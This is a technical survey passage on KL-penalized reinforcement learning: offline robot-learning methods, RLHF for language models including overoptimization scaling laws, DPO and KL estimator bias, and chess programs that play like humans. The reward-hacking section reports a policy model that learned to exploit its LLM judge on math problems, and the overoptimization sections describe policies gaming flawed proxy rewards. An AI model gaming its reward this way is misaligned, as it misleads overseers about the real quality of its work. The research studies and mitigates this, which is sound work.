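The optimal penalized policy is the anchor multiplied by exp(Q/λ) and rescaled, so an algorithm can aim for that distribution directly. AWAC, which Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) introduced, does so without modeling the anchor. It starts from a limit on KL(π‖τ), writes down the solution and then fits a network to it using the divergence in the other order, which averages over the target's actions. The actor then maximizes the average over the records of

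log π(a|s) · exp( A(s,a)/λ ).

The advantage A(s,a) is the estimated value of the recorded action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that situation. The method is behavioral cloning with weights, where a recorded action whose advantage is λ higher than another's counts e times as much. Since every action in the sum comes from the records, the actor never learns to imitate one that isn't there. The critic still has to rate actions from the current policy, both for the advantage and for its own targets, and some of those actions may be missing from the records.

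Nair and colleagues wanted robots to learn first from recorded data and then keep improving through practice. They found that methods with a separate anchor model improved slowly during practice, because the model fitted the incoming data poorly and this made the penalty too restrictive. They tested their method, AWAC, on a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 human demonstrations for each task and 500 more attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. The hand learned to turn a pen to a target angle after 120,000 steps of practice, or about 20 minutes. Most competing methods could not open a door or move a ball to a target in the available time.

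They also trained three physical robots. A claw learned to turn a valve from 10 demonstrations in which a person guided its fingers by hand. A robot arm learned to open a drawer from 10 demonstrations given with a 3D mouse, and a four-fingered hand learned to reposition an object from 19. Nair and colleagues again added attempts by clones to the demonstrations. AWAC performed about as well as the best alternative before practice and then improved steadily, while the other methods improved slowly or not at all.

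TD3+BC needs even fewer changes to an ordinary algorithm. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) took TD3, an actor-critic method, and added a single cloning term, so that the actor maximizes the average of

Q(s,π(s)) − λ · (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. (They put the weight on Q instead, which is equivalent.) If the agent and the anchor were bell curves with the same fixed spread, their KL divergence would be proportional to the squared distance between their means, so this term is close to a KL penalty that ignores differences in spread. Fujimoto and Gu also rescale each feature of the situation to a common range. They matched the best algorithms of the time while more than halving the running time. They see no fundamental reason to prefer any one divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses TD3+BC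 to introduce the trade-off between improving on the data and staying near them.

Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline algorithm they evaluated, including their own, could produce a policy with a good average score that still did very badly in some episodes. The policy's score also depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained by acting in the environment varied less. In a real offline application, the designer gets one policy and can't keep training until it behaves well.

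### Lower estimates and recorded actions only: CQL and IQL

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which dates from 2020, changes the critic rather than the actor. In addition to the usual error in the value targets, the critic minimizes the average over the records of

λ · [ log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ],

where the sum runs over all possible actions b and a is the recorded action. The first term is a softened maximum of the estimates. Reducing it lowers the highest estimates most, and the second term raises those for recorded actions. In the robot example, CQL pushes down the estimate for the lunge until a step looks better, because no record pulls it back up. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that BRAC, by contrast, subtracts a divergence explicitly from the critic's target. CQL requires no clone, but with continuous actions it has to estimate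 the sum from samples, which adds computation. It also relied on changes to the network and the training procedure, and its performance dropped on many tasks when Fujimoto and Gu removed them.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, from 2021, avoids unseen actions altogether. It trains a second function V(s) to estimate what the better recorded actions are worth, by minimizing the average of

w · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²,

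where the weight w is m when Q(s,a) is above V(s) and 1 − m when it is below. With m = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. With m = 0.9, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a situation are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V is then 9 instead of 5. The critic's target is r + γ · V(s′), which contains no next action, so training never needs a value for an action outside the records. The policy comes from weighted cloning, as in AWAC.

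### Benchmark scores and design details

Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets for simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to a reference expert. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) updated TD3+BC with design choices from later papers. The result, ReBRAC, uses three hidden layers instead of two, normalizes the activations inside the critic, and trains on larger batches for the locomotion tasks. It also penalizes squared distance from the recorded action in both the critic's target and the actor's objective, with a separate weight for each.

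| Method | Locomotion, 18 datasets | Maze navigation, 6 datasets | Robot hand, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC by the same procedure, then tested the best settings on ten new training runs. They took the CQL scores from earlier papers, so the comparison with CQL is less even. On the two datasets from the largest maze, TD3+BC scored zero, while ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4. Part of this gain came from raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 rather than from the anchor. This change was vital because the agent earns a reward only on reaching the goal, and a higher γ gives that distant reward more weight. The distance measure was the same squared error throughout, so the ReBRAC results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the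 choice of divergence is rarely the deciding factor.

Tarasov and colleagues judged that the locomotion scores had saturated by 2023, and they added tests in which the agent sees only images. In the image tests with a walking robot, ReBRAC scored 92.7 when the data mixed expert and mediocre behavior and 52.5 when the data were only mediocre. The mazes, the harder hand tasks and the image tasks with weaker data left more room for improvement.

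### Overconfident clones

A clone can be a harmful anchor even when it predicts the recorded actions well. The first section described an experiment in which the penalty exploded as researchers reduced a clone's spread. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* also explains why ordinary clones have this fault. Such a clone usually outputs a bell curve over actions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training fits both only in recorded situations. In the experiments, the variance (σ²) shrank toward zero in other situations, where caution calls for a wider curve, and kept shrinking as training continued.

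For two bell curves, the divergence is

KL(π‖τ) = log(σ_τ/σ_π) + [ σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_τ)² ] / (2σ_τ²) − ½.

If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the anchor's standard deviation falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 2,500 nats. The gradient that pulls an action at distance 0.5 back toward the anchor's mean grows with 1/σ_τ², from 2 to 5,000. The penalty is therefore strongest in unfamiliar situations, where the clone's prediction of the expert's action is least reliable. This is mainly a danger for agents that practice, because an offline algorithm such as BRAC applies the penalty only in recorded situations.

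A lower limit on the variance keeps the penalty finite but still pulls the agent toward poor guesses in unfamiliar situations. All the standard clones in the experiments already had such a limit. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either. The proposed fix replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. The agent then stays close to the expert near the demonstrations and explores more freely elsewhere.

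With this anchor, the simulated hand opened the door in 90 percent of attempts after 100,000 steps of practice, while AWAC needed four times as many steps. To confirm that the variance was responsible, the researchers gave several anchors the same means and changed only how they computed the variance. The means alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time. Agents whose anchors took their variance from neural networks reached at most 20 percent success and then got worse, while the Gaussian process's variance led to nearly 100 percent. On HalfCheetah, a single demonstration worked as well as fifteen. The main drawback is the amount of computation, which rises with the number of recorded points. With 15,000 points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

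### Flow and diffusion anchors

A single bell curve also misrepresents behavior that splits into distinct choices. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean of their actions leads into it. The squared distance in TD3+BC has the same problem, because the action with the smallest average squared distance to both groups lies between them.

Recent offline methods therefore use flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over several small steps. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) gives the training rule for a flow, which mixes a recorded action a with a random noise vector ε as (1 − t)ε + ta, for a random t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction a − ε from the mixture, t and the situation. To generate an action, the program starts from fresh noise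 and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the model can represent both passing on the left and passing on the right without the collision in between.

The repeated steps make training slow, because both actor and critic need actions from the policy at every update. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps BRAC's penalized actor-critic framework but trains a flow policy that produces an action in one step. The flow-anchored method instead penalizes departures from the recorded behavior without running the steps. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ability of flows to compute how probable an action is under the recorded behavior. It anchors the actor to the flow and lowers the critic's estimates for actions that are improbable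 under the flow, combining the approaches of BRAC and CQL. In these methods the anchor describes varied behavior better, but the reason for staying near it is the same as in BCQ.

### When the records are human

Most of the evidence in this section concerns anchors to data produced by programs, not people. The BRAC datasets came from half-trained programs with added noise, and D4RL's locomotion data also came from programs. An anchor to such data only protects the agent from its own bad estimates. The scores measure only reward, not whether a policy resembles the behavior in its data.

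D4RL's robot-hand tasks do include human demonstrations, and results on them are much weaker. On the pen task, cloning the human demonstrations scored 34.4 and ReBRAC scored 103.5, so learning from rewards helped a great deal. On the other three tasks (opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball), the best scores by any method using human data were 9.9, 4.4 and 0.2. ReBRAC scored over 100 on all three with data from a trained expert program. The human datasets have only about 25 demonstrations per task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human behavior from that of having little data.

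People differ from a single trained program in ways that affect these methods. They solve the same problem in different ways, which favors an anchor more flexible than a bell curve. Skilled people also rarely show what happens after a serious mistake, so the critic has little data on the actions that are most important to rate low. Practice can supply that data. On a version of the door task that rewarded only success, AWAC and the Gaussian-process method both started from 25 imperfect demonstrations and learned through practice to open the door reliably.

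## KL penalties in training language models on human preferences, from 2019

Language models have trillions of words of text to imitate, far more human behavior than the robot hands had. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Ordinary training on documents raises the probability of the token the writer put next. This is behavioral cloning, so a model trained on human text is an imitation policy, though it imitates a mixture of many writers rather than any one person.

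Training on human preferences starts from a policy of this kind and rewards it for answers that people are likely to prefer. A penalty on KL(π‖τ), averaged over text the policy generates, keeps the policy π near an anchor τ, usually the policy it started from.

### How human the anchor is

Designers usually fine-tune the raw model on example answers before using it as the anchor. If people wrote the examples, this is a second round of cloning, from a narrower group. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started from policies fine-tuned on demonstrations that people had written for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

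The connection to human behavior weakens when the anchor is itself the product of reward training. By the formula in the first section, an optimal first round turns the human model τ into a policy proportional to τ · exp(r₁/λ₁). A second round anchored to that policy has an optimum proportional to τ · exp(r₁/λ₁ + r₂/λ₂). Two rounds with the same reward and λ = 1 therefore have the same optimum as a single round with λ = 0.5, although the second round's penalty measures only the departure from the first round's policy. Training on synthetic text has a similar effect, because a model that learns from another model's answers clones that model, including any changes from reward training.

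*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, as its anchor. A policy near this anchor resembles a chatbot more than a typical human writer. This matters if the anchor is meant to preserve human conventions or the presumed safety of ordinary human behavior, but not if it only has to keep a learned reward accurate.

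### The training loop

No one has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The designers collect such comparisons and train a second network, the reward model r(x,y), to score an answer y to a prompt x. They fit it so that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward difference of 0 means that people split evenly, a difference of 1.1 means that they prefer the first answer three to one, and 2.2 means nine to one.

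The policy then writes answers to many prompts. Each token it writes receives the reward

−λ · [ log π(token) − log τ(token) ],

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The last token also receives r(x,y). Summed over the answer, the log-ratios are an estimate of KL(π‖τ) from one sample. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the anchor gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with λ = 0.02 the token costs 0.046. A token that the policy makes less likely than the anchor does earns a bonus when it comes up. Finally, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy toward higher reward, in steps that keep each new policy near the previous one.

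Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so some designers use an adaptive coefficient, which steers toward a target divergence. After each batch, the program sets

λ ← λ · (1 + 0.1 · e),

where e is the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, cut off at ±0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, λ rises by 2 percent. This makes the penalty behave like a KL budget.

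### From melodies to InstructGPT

The per-token penalty used for language models was adapted from work on music generation. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had learned to continue melodies. Their reward came from rules of music theory, and a KL penalty kept the network's output close to the melodies it had learned from. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the rules with a reward model trained on people's choices, and used the adaptive coefficient described above. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to summarize articles.

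Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the method in 2020 to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also observed overoptimization when they varied the penalty strength and asked people to rate the results. As the policies moved away from the anchor, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement.

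In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues scaled the method up to 175 billion parameters for InstructGPT. Preference training lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks, and a hundredfold increase in the penalty weight λ did not fully restore them. Mixing ordinary training on web text into the reinforcement learning worked better. The penalty therefore protected the policy's existing skills less reliably than it had in Minecraft.

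### Gao's stand-in for human judgment

Measuring overoptimization in detail requires far more human judgments than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. On 90,000 of these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

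They compared PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the anchor and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from the anchor is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves as functions of d, the square root of KL(π‖τ), with the anchor's average gold score set to zero. The other rows of the table follow from the fitted formulas.

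| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d · (α − β · d) | d · (α − β · log d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which all gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 at 4 nats, and at 16 nats it is no better than the anchor's. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain near the anchor, where its slope is infinite.

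The gold-score curve bent down less with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

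The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than the smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. It never falls, though, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to favor length and then reward the policy for answers that are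 far too long.

### What the explicit penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several values of the KL penalty coefficient λ. The penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. It made gains level off earlier, much as stopping training would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

AlphaStar, by contrast, became much stronger with the penalty, but its reward for winning at StarCraft measured the actual goal. When the reward was a flawed proxy, the penalty determined how far the policy moved but did not direct it toward better answers.

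A penalty can still be more practical than stopping early, because the gold score isn't available in real training and a penalized policy eventually stops drifting from the anchor. PPO also implicitly penalizes departures from the most recent policy. This implicit penalty slowed the drift from the anchor and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

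The comparison used GPT-3-generation models of a single size, with 1.2 billion parameters each for the policy and the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that the comparison may be especially sensitive to the training settings. The gold model was a network similar to its proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would not make. It also cannot capture cases where people's choices differ from what they want.

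KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged by many more nats than best-of-n for the same gain, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts reinforcement learning more than best-of-n.

Collecting new comparisons during training should reduce overoptimization. If the researchers' formula holds in every round and the distances covered in each round add up to d, retraining the reward model k times raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. The researchers did not test this prediction.

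### Comparisons limit how far to go

The square root in these curves follows from the first section's formula, under a simple assumption. Suppose the true rewards of the anchor's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best possible value of reward minus penalty is λ · log Z, where Z is now the anchor's average of exp(r/λ). For normal rewards this comes to the anchor's average reward plus s²/(2λ). A policy with a divergence of K nats therefore gains at most

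λK + s²/(2λ).

This bound holds for every λ and is smallest at λ = s/√(2K), where it equals s · √(2K). With K = 8 nats, the average reward can rise by at most four standard deviations, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

Aouad and colleagues prove this limit and add a second one, from the amount of preference data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the others. The highest of 2M normally distributed rewards is only about s · √(2 log 2M) above average. The full result is

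gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The logarithm makes extra data look discouraging. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent.

They tested the dependence on M using more recent models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers drew 8,192 answers from the anchor and either picked the one with the highest proxy score or reweighted them all by exp(r/λ). The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy without label noise, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 57.1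 percent for a straight line in M. A fit to log M explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(log M) specifically.

Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 answers rather than training a policy. Reweighting that many answers cannot produce a divergence above 9 nats, so their test does not show what reinforcement learning does at larger divergences. The theorem also assumes independent rewards, whereas a good reward model learns features that many answers share.

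### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference, with the anchor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the penalty helps define the goal, and PPO is one way to reach it.

Gao and colleagues use the interpretation to suggest why policy size mattered so little. A larger policy may just be a better prior that models the human demonstrations more accurately, while the evidence from the reward stays the same.

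Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one answer to another three to one, the reward difference is log 3. With λ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the anchor's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other by 3. With λ = 0.1 it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and with λ = 0.02, InstructGPT's default, by 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³. At penalty strengths common in practice, the optimal policy therefore turns a mild majority preference into near certainty. Training may stop long before the policy reaches that optimum, which is one reason the measured divergence can be more informative than λ.

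### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that the closed-form solution makes it possible to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts by solving that formula for the reward, which gives

r(x,y) = λ · log( π*(y|x)/τ(y|x) ) + λ · log Z(x).

Z(x) is intractable, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the probability of that choice is

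σ( λ · log( π(w|x)/τ(w|x) ) − λ · log( π(l|x)/τ(l|x) ) ).

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. This is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers, with the anchor supplying a probability for each answer.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l relative to the anchor. The formula then predicts that people choose w 53 percent of the time. To bring the prediction to 90 percent, the policy must raise the odds of w over l to about e²², or more than 3 billion, times their value under the anchor.

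The derivation of DPO assumes that the data show how often people prefer each answer, but each pair usually has just one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so the formula sets no limit on how far the policy moves. DPO also never samples from the policy during training, and its loss doesn't directly measure the divergence on new text.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also overoptimize, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The curve Gao had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

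### Diversity

Preference training usually makes a model's answers more alike. Using 7-billion-parameter models, Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that summaries of the same post varied much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Their reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but it did not preserve the anchor's variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, an objective that gives no credit for variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in a theoretical model of planning tasks, that diversity declines continuously without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy keeps some of the anchor's variety but scores lower on its training tasks. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the anchor is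 already capable, but with a weak anchor the penalty may mainly hinder learning.

Even the exact optimum can be narrow when λ is small, as GX-Chen and colleagues show for correct answers with equal rewards. Suppose the anchor gives one correct solution a probability of 0.09 and another 0.01, and wrong answers share the rest. With a reward of 1 for either solution, λ = 0.1 and a penalty on KL(π‖τ), the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. It keeps the anchor's nine-to-one ratio between the two solutions and almost never produces anything else. Better optimization would not make the rare solution more frequent, because this ratio is already optimal under the objective.

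*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a different reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between a desired distribution and the anchor. This reward is positive for answers that the anchor produces too rarely, and the optimum is exactly the desired distribution, however varied it is. Ordinary preference rewards don't include this correction, because they score each answer on its own.

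A model can give a narrower range of answers without forgetting more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, which averages over the target's answers, pulls probability away from old behavior to cover everything in the new data. Reinforcement learning works with the model's own samples and can shift one kind of answer toward higher reward while leaving others alone. InstructGPT's lower scores on public benchmarks show that reinforcement learning does not fully prevent forgetting.

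### Reward hacking and a rival to the penalty

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through flaws in the proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics, in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged a policy with 0.5 billion. Although the judge had access to the correct answer, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and the policy's true score collapsed.

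The researchers argue that a KL penalty slows learning because it restricts all changes to the policy, including changes toward good answers. They instead subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the reward. A long gradient means a small change in the policy would change the reward sharply. They expect such sharp changes to reflect errors in the proxy more often than real differences in quality. In the mathematics example, the gradient grew just as the hacking began.

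Ackermann and colleagues report that this method achieved higher GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty in preference training, and that it prevented the policy from exploiting the judge in mathematics. But their proof assumes continuous actions and a smoothly changing true reward, and it does not rule out broad regions where the proxy is consistently wrong. A policy that learned to write long answers could be in such a region.

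### Biased estimates of the divergence

Many of these results depend on code that estimates the KL divergence correctly, and common implementations do not. Suppose the policy π gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the anchor τ gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL(π‖τ) is 0.144 nats. Implementations use three different estimates of it, each computed from a single sampled token.

| Estimate | If A comes up | If B comes up | Average | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
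|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = log(π/τ) | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | Zero |
| k2 = ½ · (log(π/τ))² | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | That of KL(π‖τ) |
| k3 = τ/π − 1 + log(π/τ) | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | That of KL(τ‖π) |

An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average but have the wrong gradient, because the policy also determines which tokens are sampled, and a program that differentiates only the formula misses that effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. They also found code that ignores a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

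Shah and colleagues measured the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, with λ between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, where the penalty only adds noise, training became unstable in several runs. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every λ.

GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, usually places k3 in the loss. Training this way was stable, probably because it in effect penalized KL(τ‖π) at each token, which is also a sensible way to stay near an anchor. Placing k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, worked better. With λ = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on college science questions outside the training subject. Llama's were 16 percent higher in mathematics and 4 percent higher in science.

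These runs used checkable answers as the reward, so they don't show whether the better estimate also reduces overoptimization of a learned reward model. With either stable version, a smaller λ gave higher scores. The penalty was more useful when the training samples came from outdated copies of the policy, as happens when many machines work in parallel. In that setting, both stable versions with λ = 0.005 prevented breakdowns that occurred without a penalty.

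## Chess and Go programs that play like people, from 2020

The reward in chess is exact, because the rules determine who has won, whereas a language model's learned reward is a rough estimate of what people want. Chess programs have also been stronger than any human since about 2005. An anchor to human play therefore has a different purpose in chess, which is to make programs more useful to human players. People find the strongest programs' moves hard to learn from, and a program that plays more like a person could be a better practice partner or teacher.

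### Maia

Chess websites usually create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong program looks. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker person. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1525, and sorted them into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. They drew about 500,000 test positions from each band, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

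Stockfish, the leading chess program, chose the human move in 33 to 41 percent of positions, depending on how far ahead it searched. At every search depth, it matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the deepest searches best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players. Limiting the search made Stockfish play worse, but not like a weak human. Leela, an open-source program that learns from self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, chose the human move at most 46 percent of the time.

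McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained Maia, a set of nine networks with much the same design as Leela's. Each learned by behavioral cloning from 12 million human games in one rating band. The networks predicted up to 52.9 percent of human moves correctly, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Even in the worst pairing, the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46 percent of the moves of players rated 1100.

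Maia plays the move that its network considers most probable, without looking ahead. When the researchers added a tree search with ten simulations per move, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no difference. Looking ahead seemed unable to make a program stronger without also making it less human.

### Tree search as a penalized objective

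Jacob and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same Maia networks, by adjusting how strongly the human policy restrains the search. Their program searches with AlphaGo's selection rule. At each position s, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · τ(a|s) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations through move a so far. Each simulation stops at a new position, and a network estimates who will win from there. τ(a|s) is the probability that the human policy gives move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c, which the papers call c_puct, sets the weight of the human policy. When the search ends, the program chooses the most visited move or picks one at random, with probability proportional to its visits.

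Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these visit counts approximately solve a KL-penalized problem. Let A be the number of legal moves, and let

π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N) and λ = c · √N / (A + N).

Here π(a) is the move's share of the visits, with one extra visit counted for every legal move. Substituting both into the selection rule turns it into

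Q(s,a) + λ · τ(a|s) / π(a).

This is exactly the slope, with respect to π(a), of the objective

Σ π(a) · Q(s,a) − λ · KL(τ‖π).

Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose share is most worth increasing, and the visit lowers that move's score. The shares stop changing when every score equals the same constant μ. Solving for π(a) then gives π(a) = λτ(a|s)/(μ − Q(s,a)), the optimum that the first section gave for a penalty on KL(τ‖π).

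Jacob and colleagues print this objective with a plus sign before the divergence. This must be a misprint, because a program maximizing that objective would gain by moving away from human play. The weight they give also grows as c · √N, whereas the λ of Grill and colleagues shrinks roughly as c/√N once visits far outnumber legal moves. With a fixed number of simulations, both weights are proportional to c, so neither error affects the experiments.

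A designer can thus loosen the anchor by lowering c or running more simulations. In a position with 30 legal moves and c = 2, λ is 0.18 after 50 visits, 0.07 after 800 and 0.02 after 10,000. Suppose people only ever consider two of the 30 moves, and the search rates the less popular one 0.1 higher, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table gives the less popular move's share at the optimum after 50 visits.

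| c | λ | Share if people play the move 40% of the time | Share if people play it 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 43% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 54% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 78% | 57% |

At c = 2, the search can change which move the program prefers when people play several moves about equally often, but moves that people rarely play remain unlikely. At c = 0.5, the program's first choice can be a move that one player in fifty would make.

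Fifty visits only roughly approximate these shares. Grill and colleagues prove that if the optimum stays fixed, no share is off by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), which is 0.36 here and 0.035 after 800 visits. They also modified AlphaZero, the program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. Their version computes the optimum directly from the Q values, and it outperformed the original, especially with few simulations.

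The search applies the same rule at every position, including those where the opponent is to move, so a program with a human policy rates its own moves assuming that the opponent will also play somewhat like a person.

### When search makes predictions better

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move with several values of c. For chess they used three Maia networks, each predicting the moves of players at a different rating. For Go they cloned a policy from about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The table shows move-prediction accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 0.1.

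| Policy | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

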